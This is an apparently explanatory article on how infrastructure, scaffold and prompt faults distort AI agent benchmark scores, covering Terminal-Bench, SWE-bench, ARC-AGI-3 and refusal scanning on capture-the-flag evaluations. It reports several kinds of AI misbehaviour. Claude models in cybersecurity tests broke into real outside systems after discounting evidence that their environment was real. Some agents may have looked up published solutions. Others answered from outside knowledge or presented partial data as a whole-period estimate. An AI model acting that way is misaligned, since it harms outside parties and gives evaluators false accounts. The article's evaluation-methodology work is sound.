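Kirgis and colleagues cite HAL and another study for the claim that tool use errors "account for upwards of 50% of failed tasks". HAL's counts do not show that these errors caused the failures. In HAL, Kapoor and colleagues say they cannot tell whether fixing an error would have let the agent finish or only exposed the next one. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure and replay the episode with the error corrected, which they could not afford.

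### Restoring the missing tools

An easier test is to install the missing tool and rerun the same tasks with the same model and scaffold. Each task needs several attempts with and without the tool, because an agent may pass on a second attempt even when nothing has changed.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, ran this test on InterCode, a set of capture-the-flag challenges at roughly secondary-school level. GPT-4o attempted each of 79 tasks five times in Inspect's default scaffold and passed 68.6% of the attempts. The researchers used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck. Many involved missing tools, so they then used Docent to group the tools the agent had tried to call. They installed eight programs and six Python packages, including a cryptography library and a program that extracts data hidden in images, and turned on network access. GPT-4o then passed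 78% of its attempts.

The gain of 9.4 points is about 37 of the 395 episodes. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 3 points even if every episode is treated as independent.

It is less clear which change produced the gain. The announcement credits the added packages, but the second run also had network access, which was decisive for at least one task. Task 7 requires the agent to download and run a program, and GPT-4o solved it reliably once it could reach the internet. Network access also lets an agent install some missing packages itself.

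Network access may also have helped the agent look up solutions instead of solving the challenges. InterCode's challenges come from picoCTF, a public competition, and people post solutions online. Meng and colleagues mention one such write-up. An evaluator could separate these effects by adding a third run that has the packages but no network, and by searching the second run's tool calls for visits to pages with solutions.

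Docent can also resume a single episode from a saved snapshot after the researcher changes one thing. This is close to the replay that HAL could not afford, but done by hand for a few tasks. After the repairs, GPT-4o still failed 11 tasks in all five attempts. Two of those tasks required viewing an image, which the scaffold did not support. When the researchers supplied the characters shown in one of the images, the agent solved that task, so the missing image viewer had evidently stopped it before.

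In Task 70, the agent had to find a flag hidden in a filesystem. It struggled to mount the filesystem, which looked like the reason it failed. The researchers had it use `fls`, a program that lists the files on a disk image. This got it past the obstacle but did not improve its solve rate. It found the flag only after a second hint, about the unused space near a suspicious file. A scan for tool errors would have counted this failure as a tool problem, but the replay showed that the agent also hadn't thought to search that space.

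Some evaluators remove tasks that require a missing resource instead of supplying it. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* now leaves out 22 of the original 100 challenges because they require internet access, and runs the remaining 78. This is a reasonable way to keep agents away from published solutions, but a score on those 78 tasks is not comparable with the 78% that GPT-4o reached on 79 tasks with internet access.

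Evaluators can check for missing tools before they run a benchmark. The simplest way is to open a shell in the container, with the agent's user account and network setting, and try every program and package that the prompt mentions. Running the reference solution in the same container tests more, because the solution also needs the right files and permissions. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, includes such runs in its review of new tasks.

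Neither check finds tools that agents try to use but that the prompt and the reference solution never mention. To find those, the evaluator needs to do a small pilot run and count the calls that failed because the program was not installed, grouped by program and by task. A program that agents try to call on a dozen tasks is probably worth installing, but one that an agent called only once may not be a real program.

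### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

Containers have two memory settings, a guaranteed allocation that the machine reserves for the container and a kill limit at which the system terminates it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes what happened when the company set both to the same value.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each of its 89 tasks. Anthropic's setup treated the recommendation as both the guarantee and the limit. If the recommendation was 4 GB, the system reserved 4 GB and killed the container if it used more, even briefly. Anthropic noticed that its scores did not match those on the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard used a different hosting service, which let containers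 temporarily exceed their allocation.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommendation (1x) to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It gives figures for three of them:

| Limit | Episodes with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
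| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The drop in errors between 1x and 3x was significant (p < 0.001), but the change in the success rate was not (p ≈ 0.40).

Anthropic's explanation is that most agents whose containers crashed at 1x were not on the way to a correct solution. The scores neither confirm nor rule this out. The crash rate fell by 3.7 points. If half of those episodes had passed once their containers survived, the success rate would have risen by 1.85 points, which is close to what Anthropic saw. The explanation therefore depends on Anthropic's inspection of the crashed episodes, and Anthropic gives no numbers for that inspection.

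Above 3x, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a pass, more than 2 points of the gain would have come from episodes without an infrastructure error. Anthropic found that the extra resources let agents use approaches that fail under a tight limit, such as installing large packages, starting resource-intensive subprocesses or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

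One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing Python's standard data science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent starts writing its solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in library, which needs much less memory. The limit determines which approach succeeds, so it could change which of two models scores higher on the task.

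A container crash during a brief memory spike is weak evidence about the agent, and a little extra memory prevents most such crashes. Adding much more memory changes what the test measures, because agents can also pass with more memory-intensive methods and the benchmark puts less weight on economical solutions. As with a token cap, the right memory limit depends on what the evaluator wants to claim, and evaluators should report the limit with the score.

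Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed allocation and a limit for every task, and setting the limit so that scores at the two values differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a limit of three times the guarantee reasonable. With few enough episodes, however, almost any difference lies within the noise, so evaluators should also decide how large a difference would matter and run enough episodes to detect it.

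The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with 10 attempts at each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory, a difference of about 35 in 2,270 episodes. Anthropic gives no significance test. At a pass rate of 80%, the difference between two independent sets of that size would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the result could be chance, although comparing results problem by problem would be more precise. The score rose at each step as memory increased, which makes a real effect more believable.

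These results agree fairly well with Epoch AI's view that the environment usually affects scores little unless it is broken or lets agents cheat. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. But leaderboard positions often depend on gaps of two or three points, and Anthropic advises scepticism about any gap below three points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction in several of its own models, though its size varied, and has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

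Time limits can have a similar effect. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page includes a summary of Transluce's work, in which GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench with the same scaffold. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of episodes and the older one in 29%, and Transluce attributes the lower score to these timeouts. The gap in timeouts is about three times the gap in scores, so many of the extra timeouts probably didn't lower the score, as with the crashes at 1x. Running both models with a longer limit would show how many did.

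Terminal-Bench's developers have since fixed defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the corrected tasks as version 2.1 (Buchanan, Linderman and Re, *Benchmarks as Software*). According to *Terminal Bench*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, nine of the 28 depended on outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release, eight had resource limits that were too tight, and the rest had instructions that did not match the tests. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points after the fixes, but the order of the agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). The faults therefore distorted the agents' scores much more than their ranking.

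Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits, and gives agents eight hours for every task. Its version numbers distinguish changes to the grader, which require re-grading stored work, from changes to the agent's environment, which require a new run. Re-grading cannot correct a memory fault, because the log does not show what the agent would have done with more memory.

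### Tasks that would not run

Evaluators sometimes leave out a task because they cannot get it to run, which changes the denominator of the score. OpenAI (2025) reported SWE-bench Verified results for its models o3 and o4-mini on a fixed subset of 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, because the other 23 did not run on the company's internal infrastructure.

Suppose an agent passes a share $s$ of the $n$ tasks that ran, out of $N$ in the benchmark. Its score $S$ on the full benchmark must then satisfy

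$$\frac{ns}{N} \le S \le \frac{ns + (N-n)}{N}.$$

The lower bound is the score the agent would have received if it had failed all the missing tasks, and the upper bound is the score if it had passed them all. For o3, which scored 69.1% on the 477 tasks, the bounds are 65.9% and 70.5%. The likely range is much narrower. If o3 had passed half of the missing tasks, its score on all 500 would have been 68.2%, less than a percentage point below the published figure.

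Other evaluators left out different numbers of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but fixed the faulty tasks and used all 500 for later releases, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI runs 484. The excluded tasks typically have tests that need network access, or code incompatible with the software versions the task specifies. Epoch AI expects the exclusions to have a negligible effect on its scores, and the arithmetic for o3 suggests this is usually right. OpenAI's comparison of o3 with o4-mini is fair in any case, since both models ran on the same 477 tasks.

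How the evaluator chooses which tasks to leave out matters more. OpenAI chose its subset by checking which tasks worked on its infrastructure, a test that does not depend on a particular agent's performance. Dropping every task where the agent's container crashed would tend to inflate the score, as excluding timed-out questions does. Evaluators should therefore drop a task only if its reference solution also fails to run, and they should drop the same tasks for every model in the comparison.

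The case is now mostly historical. OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark, and its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an archived leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026. A model with that score fails only 15 of 500 tasks, fewer than the 23 that OpenAI left out in 2025. Missing tasks matter more as scores approach 100%, so newer benchmarks will face the same problem as models improve.

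### Telling the causes apart in a log

An agent can appear to have given up when the system killed the container, a package was missing, or the agent made a mistake. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator needs each command's output and exit code (the number a program returns when it ends, with zero for success) and the container's final status.

| Cause | Tool results in the transcript | Container status | Further evidence |
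|---|---|---|---|
| Killed container | They stop, often in the middle of a command | Terminated for lack of memory (`OOMKilled` in Kubernetes), exit code 137 | Memory use reached the kill limit |
| Missing program or package | "Command not found" with exit code 127, or `ModuleNotFoundError` in Python | Normal | Other agents get the same error in the same container |
| Agent's own mistake | An error from a program that did start, such as a wrong argument or an undefined variable | Normal | The same tool works when the input is correct |

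The container status must come from the software that runs the containers, because a crashed container cannot send an error message to the agent. If the log holds only the transcript, a reader has to infer the crash from an episode that breaks off, as HAL's search on AssistantBench did. Terminal-Bench 3.0 makes this easier by labelling each episode as a pass, a fail or an error. Exit code 137 alone does not show that the container ran out of memory, since it means only that something forcibly killed the process, which a harness may also do to enforce a time limit.

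Memory can also run out without ending the episode, because the system may kill only one process inside the container, such as a package installation. The agent then sees the word "Killed" and carries on, and the harness records an ordinary failure. Some of Anthropic's gain above 3x may come from episodes like this, which do not count as infrastructure errors. Evaluators can find them by searching the tool results for exit code 137 and comparing peak memory use with the kill limit. Both memory settings belong in the resolved configuration, because a single memory figure could refer to either one.

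These fields show what happened but don't always show whose fault it was. An agent's own code may have used up the memory, for example by loading a huge file it did not need. If an agent had network access and permission to install a missing package but didn't install it, the failure is partly the agent's. In their search on CORE-Bench, Kapoor and colleagues tried to separate agent faults from environment faults by counting a dependency error as a barrier only if the agent could not get past it.

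Whether an error is the agent's fault can depend on the prompt. On one InterCode task, GPT-4o kept writing code that relied on variables from earlier commands, although each command started afresh. Meng and colleagues note that the prompt included a warning about this, so the mistake was the agent's. Without the warning, the log would have contained the same errors, but the prompt would have been partly at fault.

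## Prompts that contradict the scaffold or the environment

A benchmark and a scaffold usually have different authors, and each author writes instructions for the agent. An evaluator who combines the two sends the agent both sets of instructions, often without having compared them. If the instructions conflict, the agent can't follow both, but the log contains no error because every part of the software worked as its author intended.

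### Failed abstentions on AssistantBench

Kapoor and colleagues found a conflict of this kind on AssistantBench when they searched HAL's logs. The benchmark's instructions were to return an empty string if the agent could not find the information it needed. HAL ran the benchmark in BrowserUse, a scaffold that controls a web browser. A BrowserUse agent ends its episode with the action `done`, which has a text field and a true-or-false field, `success`. The scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and set `success` to false. The benchmark's grader treated the text as the agent's answer regardless of `success`.

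In one episode, Claude Opus 4 had to find the smallest house with at least two bedrooms and two bathrooms sold in Prince Edward Island between June 2022 and May 2024. It found a 784-square-foot house, but all the listings were dated May 2025. On the last of its 20 steps, it set `success` to false and wrote a long explanation of what it could not verify. The grader treated the explanation as an attempted answer. In another episode, the agent had an answer but could not confirm one of the criteria, so it set `success` to false and put the uncertain answer in the text. If that answer was right, the grader credited an agent that had tried to abstain.

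GPT-4.1 avoided the problem on a question about paintball venues and karting tracks in Cologne. It found no suitable pair and ended with an empty text and `success` set to true, which satisfied the benchmark even though it is an odd way to report a failed search.

Kapoor and colleagues say that the conflict reduced both accuracy and precision, but give no figures. Precision here is the average score on the questions that an agent answered. Suppose an agent answers 20 of 30 questions and abstains from the other 10. If 8 answers are right, its precision is 8/20, or 40%. If it adds an explanation to six of the abstentions, the grader counts those as answers too, and precision falls to 8/26, or 31%. Accuracy is 8/30 in both cases, because an abstention scores zero, like a wrong answer. It is harder to see how the conflict lowered accuracy, unless it also led agents to withhold answers they would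 otherwise have given.

HAL's published rates of instruction violations do not measure the effect either. Docent flagged a violation in 67.0% of failed AssistantBench episodes and 44.7% of passed ones, but that search was for unsupported answers that the agent had marked as successful, and the analysis left out abstentions. An evaluator could easily count the failed abstentions by searching HAL's public logs for final actions with `success` set to false and a non-empty text, and re-grading them as empty answers.

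AssistantBench's tasks also include an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information, because it was not sure the information was sufficient. Other models guessed anyway. When a website blocked it, o4-mini answered from what it called "external knowledge". Claude 3.7 Sonnet found only some of the ten years of snowfall data it needed and presented the result as an estimate for the whole period.

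The instruction not to guess conflicts with how the benchmark calculates accuracy. If an agent's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.4 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. An agent that follows the instruction therefore loses accuracy, though it may gain precision. A ranking by accuracy partly reflects how literally each model interprets the instruction. Nobody has published how much the instruction lowered Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy, but running the same tasks with and without it would show the difference.

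Kapoor and colleagues argue that an instruction like this belongs in the scaffold, not in the benchmark's tasks. Moving it would let developers choose wording that suits their model, but an agent that followed it would still lose points for abstaining. Subtracting points for wrong answers would remove the conflict more directly.

### A less certain case on KernelBench

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used a scanner for ambiguous answer formats on several benchmarks, including KernelBench. In KernelBench, a model writes kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The model receives a system prompt and a user prompt. One requests "only the final kernel code in a markdown code block", and the other requires code that compiles and is fully functional.

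A kernel needs another program to load and call it. A model could therefore submit either the kernel alone or the whole program, and Mohl and colleagues think this conflict may explain occasional failures. Their human graders rated possible faults from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear fault that changes pass rates). They called this one "potential", the label for a 1, meaning the evidence was inconclusive.

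That rating seems right. A code block containing a complete, working program would probably satisfy both prompts, whereas an agent on AssistantBench could satisfy the benchmark only by disregarding part of the scaffold's instructions. To judge how serious a conflict is, it helps to check whether a single response can satisfy all the instructions and the grader. Even when one can, some models will miss it and score lower for reasons that have little to do with the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

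### Comparing the prompt with the run

An evaluator can find most of these conflicts without reading whole episodes. The first raw request in the log contains the system message, the task and the tool definitions as the harness sent them. The evaluator can mark which sentences come from the benchmark and which from the scaffold. Some scaffolds add messages later, such as a reminder to submit, so a request from near the end of an episode is also worth reading. Reading these requests can expose other faults, such as the test questions that HAL found among a TAU-bench scaffold's worked examples.

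The evaluator then compares the tools the prompt names with those the scaffold supplies, the prompt's submission method with the solver's, its answer format with the one the grader parses, and its limits with those the harness enforces. In a capture-the-flag example from UK AISI's Inspect tutorial, the prompt gives the form of the flag and instructs the agent to explore with the available tools and submit what it finds. The code supplies a shell and Python, allows three attempts, stops the episode at 30 messages and passes any submission that contains the flag. The prompt doesn't contradict the code, but it omits the three attempts and the message limit, so an agent that knows only the prompt can't plan for them.

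The tutorial also includes a mathematics test whose prompt requires a last line that begins with "ANSWER:". If the grader doesn't find that line, it marks the episode incorrect and records the explanation "No answer." Evaluators can count these explanations to see how many episodes scored zero because of the format.

If the grader finds an answer, it has a model judge whether the answer matches the reference. The grader accepts only the word "yes", in capitals or lower case, so a correct answer fails if the judging model replies "Yes." with a full stop. The judge's prompt forbids additional symbols, but models don't always follow this instruction, so evaluators should also compare the judge's prompt and replies with the parser.

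A grader can be stricter or more lenient than the prompt. Mohl and colleagues describe a CORE-Bench task that asks for the colour of a line, where the grader accepts "blue" but rejects "light blue" and the matching colour code. HAL's search of CORE-Bench logs may show the opposite problem. The prompt specified the exact keys and data types for the agent's final report, and Docent flagged violations of these requirements in 62.8% of failed episodes but also in 28.1% of passed ones. Either the grader accepted reports in the wrong format, or Docent flagged some correct reports. Kapoor and colleagues did not check this search by hand. On SciCode, where the final answer had to be pure Python, Docent flagged 10.5% of failed episodes and none of the passed ones, as expected if code that doesn't run can't pass.

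### An invented example

Suppose an agent must find the total unpaid amount in a benchmark's database of invoices, and the correct answer is 1,240.50 euros. The benchmark's developers wrote the prompt for their own scaffold, but an evaluator uses the prompt with a different scaffold.

| Comparison | In the prompt | In the run | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Query the database with `run_query` | The scaffold supplies only a shell and a `submit` tool | The agent calls `run_query`, gets an error and switches to the shell |
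| Submission | Write the total to answer.txt | The grader reads only the text sent through `submit` | The agent writes the file and submits "Done" |
| Answer format | An amount such as €985.00 | The grader accepts only text that Python's `float()` can convert to a number | The grader marks "Done" as wrong, and would do the same with "€1,240.50" |
| Limits | Up to 50 steps | The harness stops the episode after 40 messages | Some episodes end after about 20 steps, in the middle of a query |

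The 40 messages amount to about 20 steps because each step produces two messages, one from the model and one with the tool's result.

The agent wastes only a step or two on the missing tool. But the prompt's instructions on submission method and answer format are each enough to make every agent that follows them fail. If the evaluator notices the word "Done" and fixes only the submission method, agents will submit "€1,240.50" and still score zero. The evaluator may then wrongly conclude that the submission method was not the problem. It is therefore best to make all four comparisons before rerunning anything.

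Evaluators can correct for a conflict over the answer format by re-grading, because the log contains the submitted text. They can also re-grade when the conflict is over the submission method, if the transcript shows what the agent wrote to the file. A conflict over the step limit or memory limit requires a new run.

Passed episodes can also reveal a mismatch. In this example, an agent passes only if it ignores the prompt and submits a plain number such as 1240.50. If every passed episode breaks the same instruction, the instruction is probably wrong.

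### When the prompt describes the wrong environment

A prompt can also describe the agent's surroundings incorrectly. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), the models' instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

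Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A reviewer needs both the prompt and the tool results to reach a judgement like this. Without the prompt, the log would look like a deliberate attack on a real company, and only the tool results show what evidence the models discounted.

The four comparisons could miss this fault, because the tools, submission method, answer format and limits may all match the prompt. The evaluator also has to test the environment before the run, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the container with the agent's own account and network settings. If the prompt describes an isolated system and the attempt succeeds, the evaluator should cut the connection, because correcting only the prompt would leave the agent able to reach real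 systems.

### How much the scaffold changes a score

Even a scaffold that agrees with the prompt can suit some models better than others. Changing only the scaffold shifted some SWE-bench Verified scores by more than 10%, and Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up an agent benchmark, especially for weaker models.

HAL compared a general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds built for particular benchmarks. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. If the general and specialised scaffolds were equally good, at least 9 wins out of 12 would occur about 7% of the time and at least 11 about 0.3%, so the SWE-bench result is much stronger evidence of a difference. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

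A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games whose rules and goals agents must work out for themselves. Scores depend on how many actions agents need compared with people. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company examined the model's attempts and found two causes of the low score, both in the harness, which here also did the scaffold's job of managing the conversation.

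The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. Losing reasoning had also lowered the scores of MiniMax's M2. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises older parts of the conversation. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives scores only for the two changes combined, so the figures don't show how much each one contributed.

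ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later tested both kinds of setup itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares its standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, with a "provider adapter" that preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The results come from games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
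|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, but those scores come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points when both are at maximum effort and 45 when both are at high effort.

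The harness also changes how much reasoning effort seems to matter. Across reasoning settings, scores span 45 points with the standard harness and only about 3 with the adapter. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since the adapter scores have almost no room to rise. But the model scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest setting, while an evaluator with only the standard results would conclude that it needs a lot of reasoning to play these games.

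Low reasoning effort unexpectedly did worse than none on the standard harness. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps. Requests from consecutive steps would show whether the notes were longer.

The gap persisted with the next version of the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, but only with a provider adapter. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). If an evaluator compared one model's adapter score with another's standard score, configuration drift would skew the comparison by about 30 points.

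### A common scaffold or a fitted one

The main argument for a common scaffold is that it makes models easier to compare. Epoch AI warns that adapting the setup to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's experiment by saying that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface. The standard harness can also still separate strong models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on it, while their scores with the adapter were 100% and 99.9%.

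OpenAI argues that the test setup should match how people use the model. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions that users of those products never encounter. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since it recommends its own API and began to investigate after a disappointing score. But ARC Prize's runs show the same effect with a newer model, and OpenAI already used the two settings in its products, so it is less likely to have tuned them to this benchmark.

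Using the same scaffold for every model may also favour some models. HAL ran Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, in two scaffolds, BrowserUse and SeeAct. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so using only one scaffold would have given one company's models an advantage. The choice of scaffold also affects cost. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The runs also used different models, so the scaffold explains only part of the ninefold difference in cost.

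The better approach depends on the question. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for testing what the best systems can do. A fitted scaffold is particularly important when an evaluator wants to rule out a dangerous capability, because a low score from an unsuitable scaffold would be falsely reassuring. To keep the comparison reasonably fair, evaluators can put the same effort into fitting a scaffold to each model, using tasks outside the test.

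Evaluators who can run both setups should report both, as ARC Prize now does, with each one labelled. The logs should include the scaffold's version and its rules for keeping or deleting earlier messages. Without those rules, a reader can't tell whether a model failed to learn from its earlier moves or no longer had them in its context.

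## Refusals and blocked requests recorded as failures

An episode can score zero because the model refused the task or the provider's safety filter blocked a request. This is especially likely in tests of hacking skill, because their tasks resemble requests that developers train models to refuse.

### From a low score to a refusal scanner

Dubois and colleagues illustrate their seven steps with a case of this kind. A model scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. The researchers ran the benchmark 10 times, for 400 episodes in total. The agent worked in a container with Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and could run shell commands and Python code. It could use up to 2.5 million tokens per episode, with no limit on time, actions or submitted flags.

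The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis, which here was quality control. The researchers wanted to know whether something other than the model's ability had lowered the score.

In the second step, the researchers collected logs in a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models and 15 challenges. These came from several evaluations, so they are a different set from the 400 Cybench episodes. The researchers kept only complete runs. This is usually sensible, but it can remove refusals from the data if a provider returns a blocked request as an error and the error ends the run.

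The third step is to explore the logs, partly by reading them. In several low-scoring transcripts, the agent declined key steps, often because they were "too dangerous", or stopped halfway through the task. To see how common this was, the researchers searched the agent's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed others, including clear refusals that used none of these keywords. Such a search can also flag messages that aren't refusals, such as an agent correctly describing a piece of code as dangerous.

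In the fourth step, the researchers narrowed their general question about the evaluation to whether refusals were causing failures, and listed the signs to look for. A direct refusal contains explicit language such as "I'm not able to". In an indirect refusal, the agent may change the subject or do something tangential.

The fifth step is to build a scanner, in this case a language model that reads a transcript and assigns it to one of four classes:

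| Class | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| No refusal | Earnestly tries to solve the task |
| Partial refusal | Refuses at some point but makes meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | Avoids the task without explicitly refusing |
| Critical refusal | Keeps refusing and never attempts the task |

The scanner reads whole transcripts because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. If it stopped at the first refusal, it could not distinguish a partial refusal from a critical one. The distinction matters for the score because an agent that partially refused may still have found the flag. The researchers tested the scanner on 10 transcripts, then on 10 more, and noticed that the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript. They fixed this by making the context clearer in the scanner's prompt.

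### Validating the scanner

The sixth step is to compare the scanner with human labels. One researcher labelled the validation set, on the grounds that whether an agent refused is fairly objective. The scanner gave the correct class in 99.0% of 400 samples and had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether there was a refusal at all. F1 combines missed refusals and false alarms in one figure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

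where $TP$ is the number of refusals the scanner found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of refusals it missed.

These results are very good, but the account of them is inconsistent. It names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanning model. It also describes the validation set as 25% of the dataset, but 25% of the 1,247 transcripts is about 312, not 400.

The F1 score also suggests an unusual mix of transcripts, with refusals making up at least half of the validation set. If the score covers all 400 samples, a value of 0.998 is possible only with a single mistake and between 200 and 332 correctly detected refusals. In a run where few episodes contain a refusal, even a low rate of false alarms could produce many of the flags, so evaluators should check the flagged episodes by hand.

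The validation results also exposed a gap in the definitions. Some models abandoned a task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the container was faulty. The researchers extended the class of indirect refusals to include agents that give up by calling the task unsolvable. When they reran the scanner on the validation set, they noticed that it was better at distinguishing between kinds of non-compliance. New transcripts would have been a stricter test, since the validation set had prompted the change.

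Counting an agent's claim that a task is unsolvable as a refusal makes it easier to mistake other problems for refusals. The agent may have failed to find a solution, which is a genuine failure, or it may be correctly reporting that a file is missing. Before counting such an episode as a refusal, an evaluator should compare the agent's claim with the tool results.

The seventh step is to use the results. Dubois and colleagues counted the refusals for each model. Refusal rates would be safer for comparing the four models, because 1,247 transcripts can't be divided equally among them. They suggest rerunning the refused episodes or testing whether certain tasks trigger more refusals, but they don't give a corrected Cybench score, so it's unclear how far refusals lowered the original one.

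### Refusals submitted as answers

An earlier audit gives a better idea of how many episodes refusals can affect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks 10 times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The agents had a shell, Python, two tools for analysing compiled programs and a `submit` tool that checked proposed flags, with no limit on submissions. An episode ended when the agent found the flag, used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window.

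One model, which the institute calls B4, refused the task in about 30% of its episodes, typically by entering its refusal in the `submit` tool. The tool treated the text as an incorrect flag, and the scaffold sent the agent a message that its submission was wrong. The agent then refused again. B4 called `submit` about 60,000 times in 710 episodes, an average of 85 per episode.

The first sign of the fault was the length of the transcripts. Most episodes with fewer than 100 messages were successful, while about 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800. In those long transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". Counting messages and tool calls costs almost nothing, so it is a good first check before paying for a language model to read the transcripts.

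Keyword search worked much better here than on Cybench, because B4's wording hardly varied. The phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of transcripts from another model, B5. A search for refusals should cover the text inside tool calls as well as ordinary messages, or it may miss refusals like B4's.

The institute's main measure was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in 10 attempts. The effect of refusals on this measure depends on how they are spread over the tasks. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt it actually makes. With 10 attempts, its chance of solving a task at least once is

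$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

If the agent refuses three of the 10 attempts at every task, its chance of solving a given task at least once falls only to $1 - 0.7^{7} \approx 92\%$. But if it refuses all 10 attempts at 30% of the tasks, it will solve only about 68% of all tasks, although the total number of refusals is the same.

Some evidence suggests that B4's refusals were concentrated on certain tasks. The institute plotted B4's failed attempts at ten tasks that no model had solved, and on seven of them B4 made almost no shell or Python calls. That 70% share is more than twice B4's overall refusal rate. The institute thinks B4's pass rate might have been much higher without the refusals, but it did not rerun B4 with them removed, so how many more tasks B4 would have solved is unknown.

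### Other faults in the same transcripts

A usage-policy flag from the provider appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. The standard refusal phrase appeared in a third as many, so counting that phrase alone would have missed most of the flagged transcripts.

Other models gave up without refusing. A1, B2 and B3 worked on a task for a while and then declared it impossible, asked the user for help or wrote instructions for the user to follow. In one message, A1 gave missing program files as the reason. This could count as an indirect refusal under the wider Cybench definition, but if the files really were missing, the fault was in the environment.

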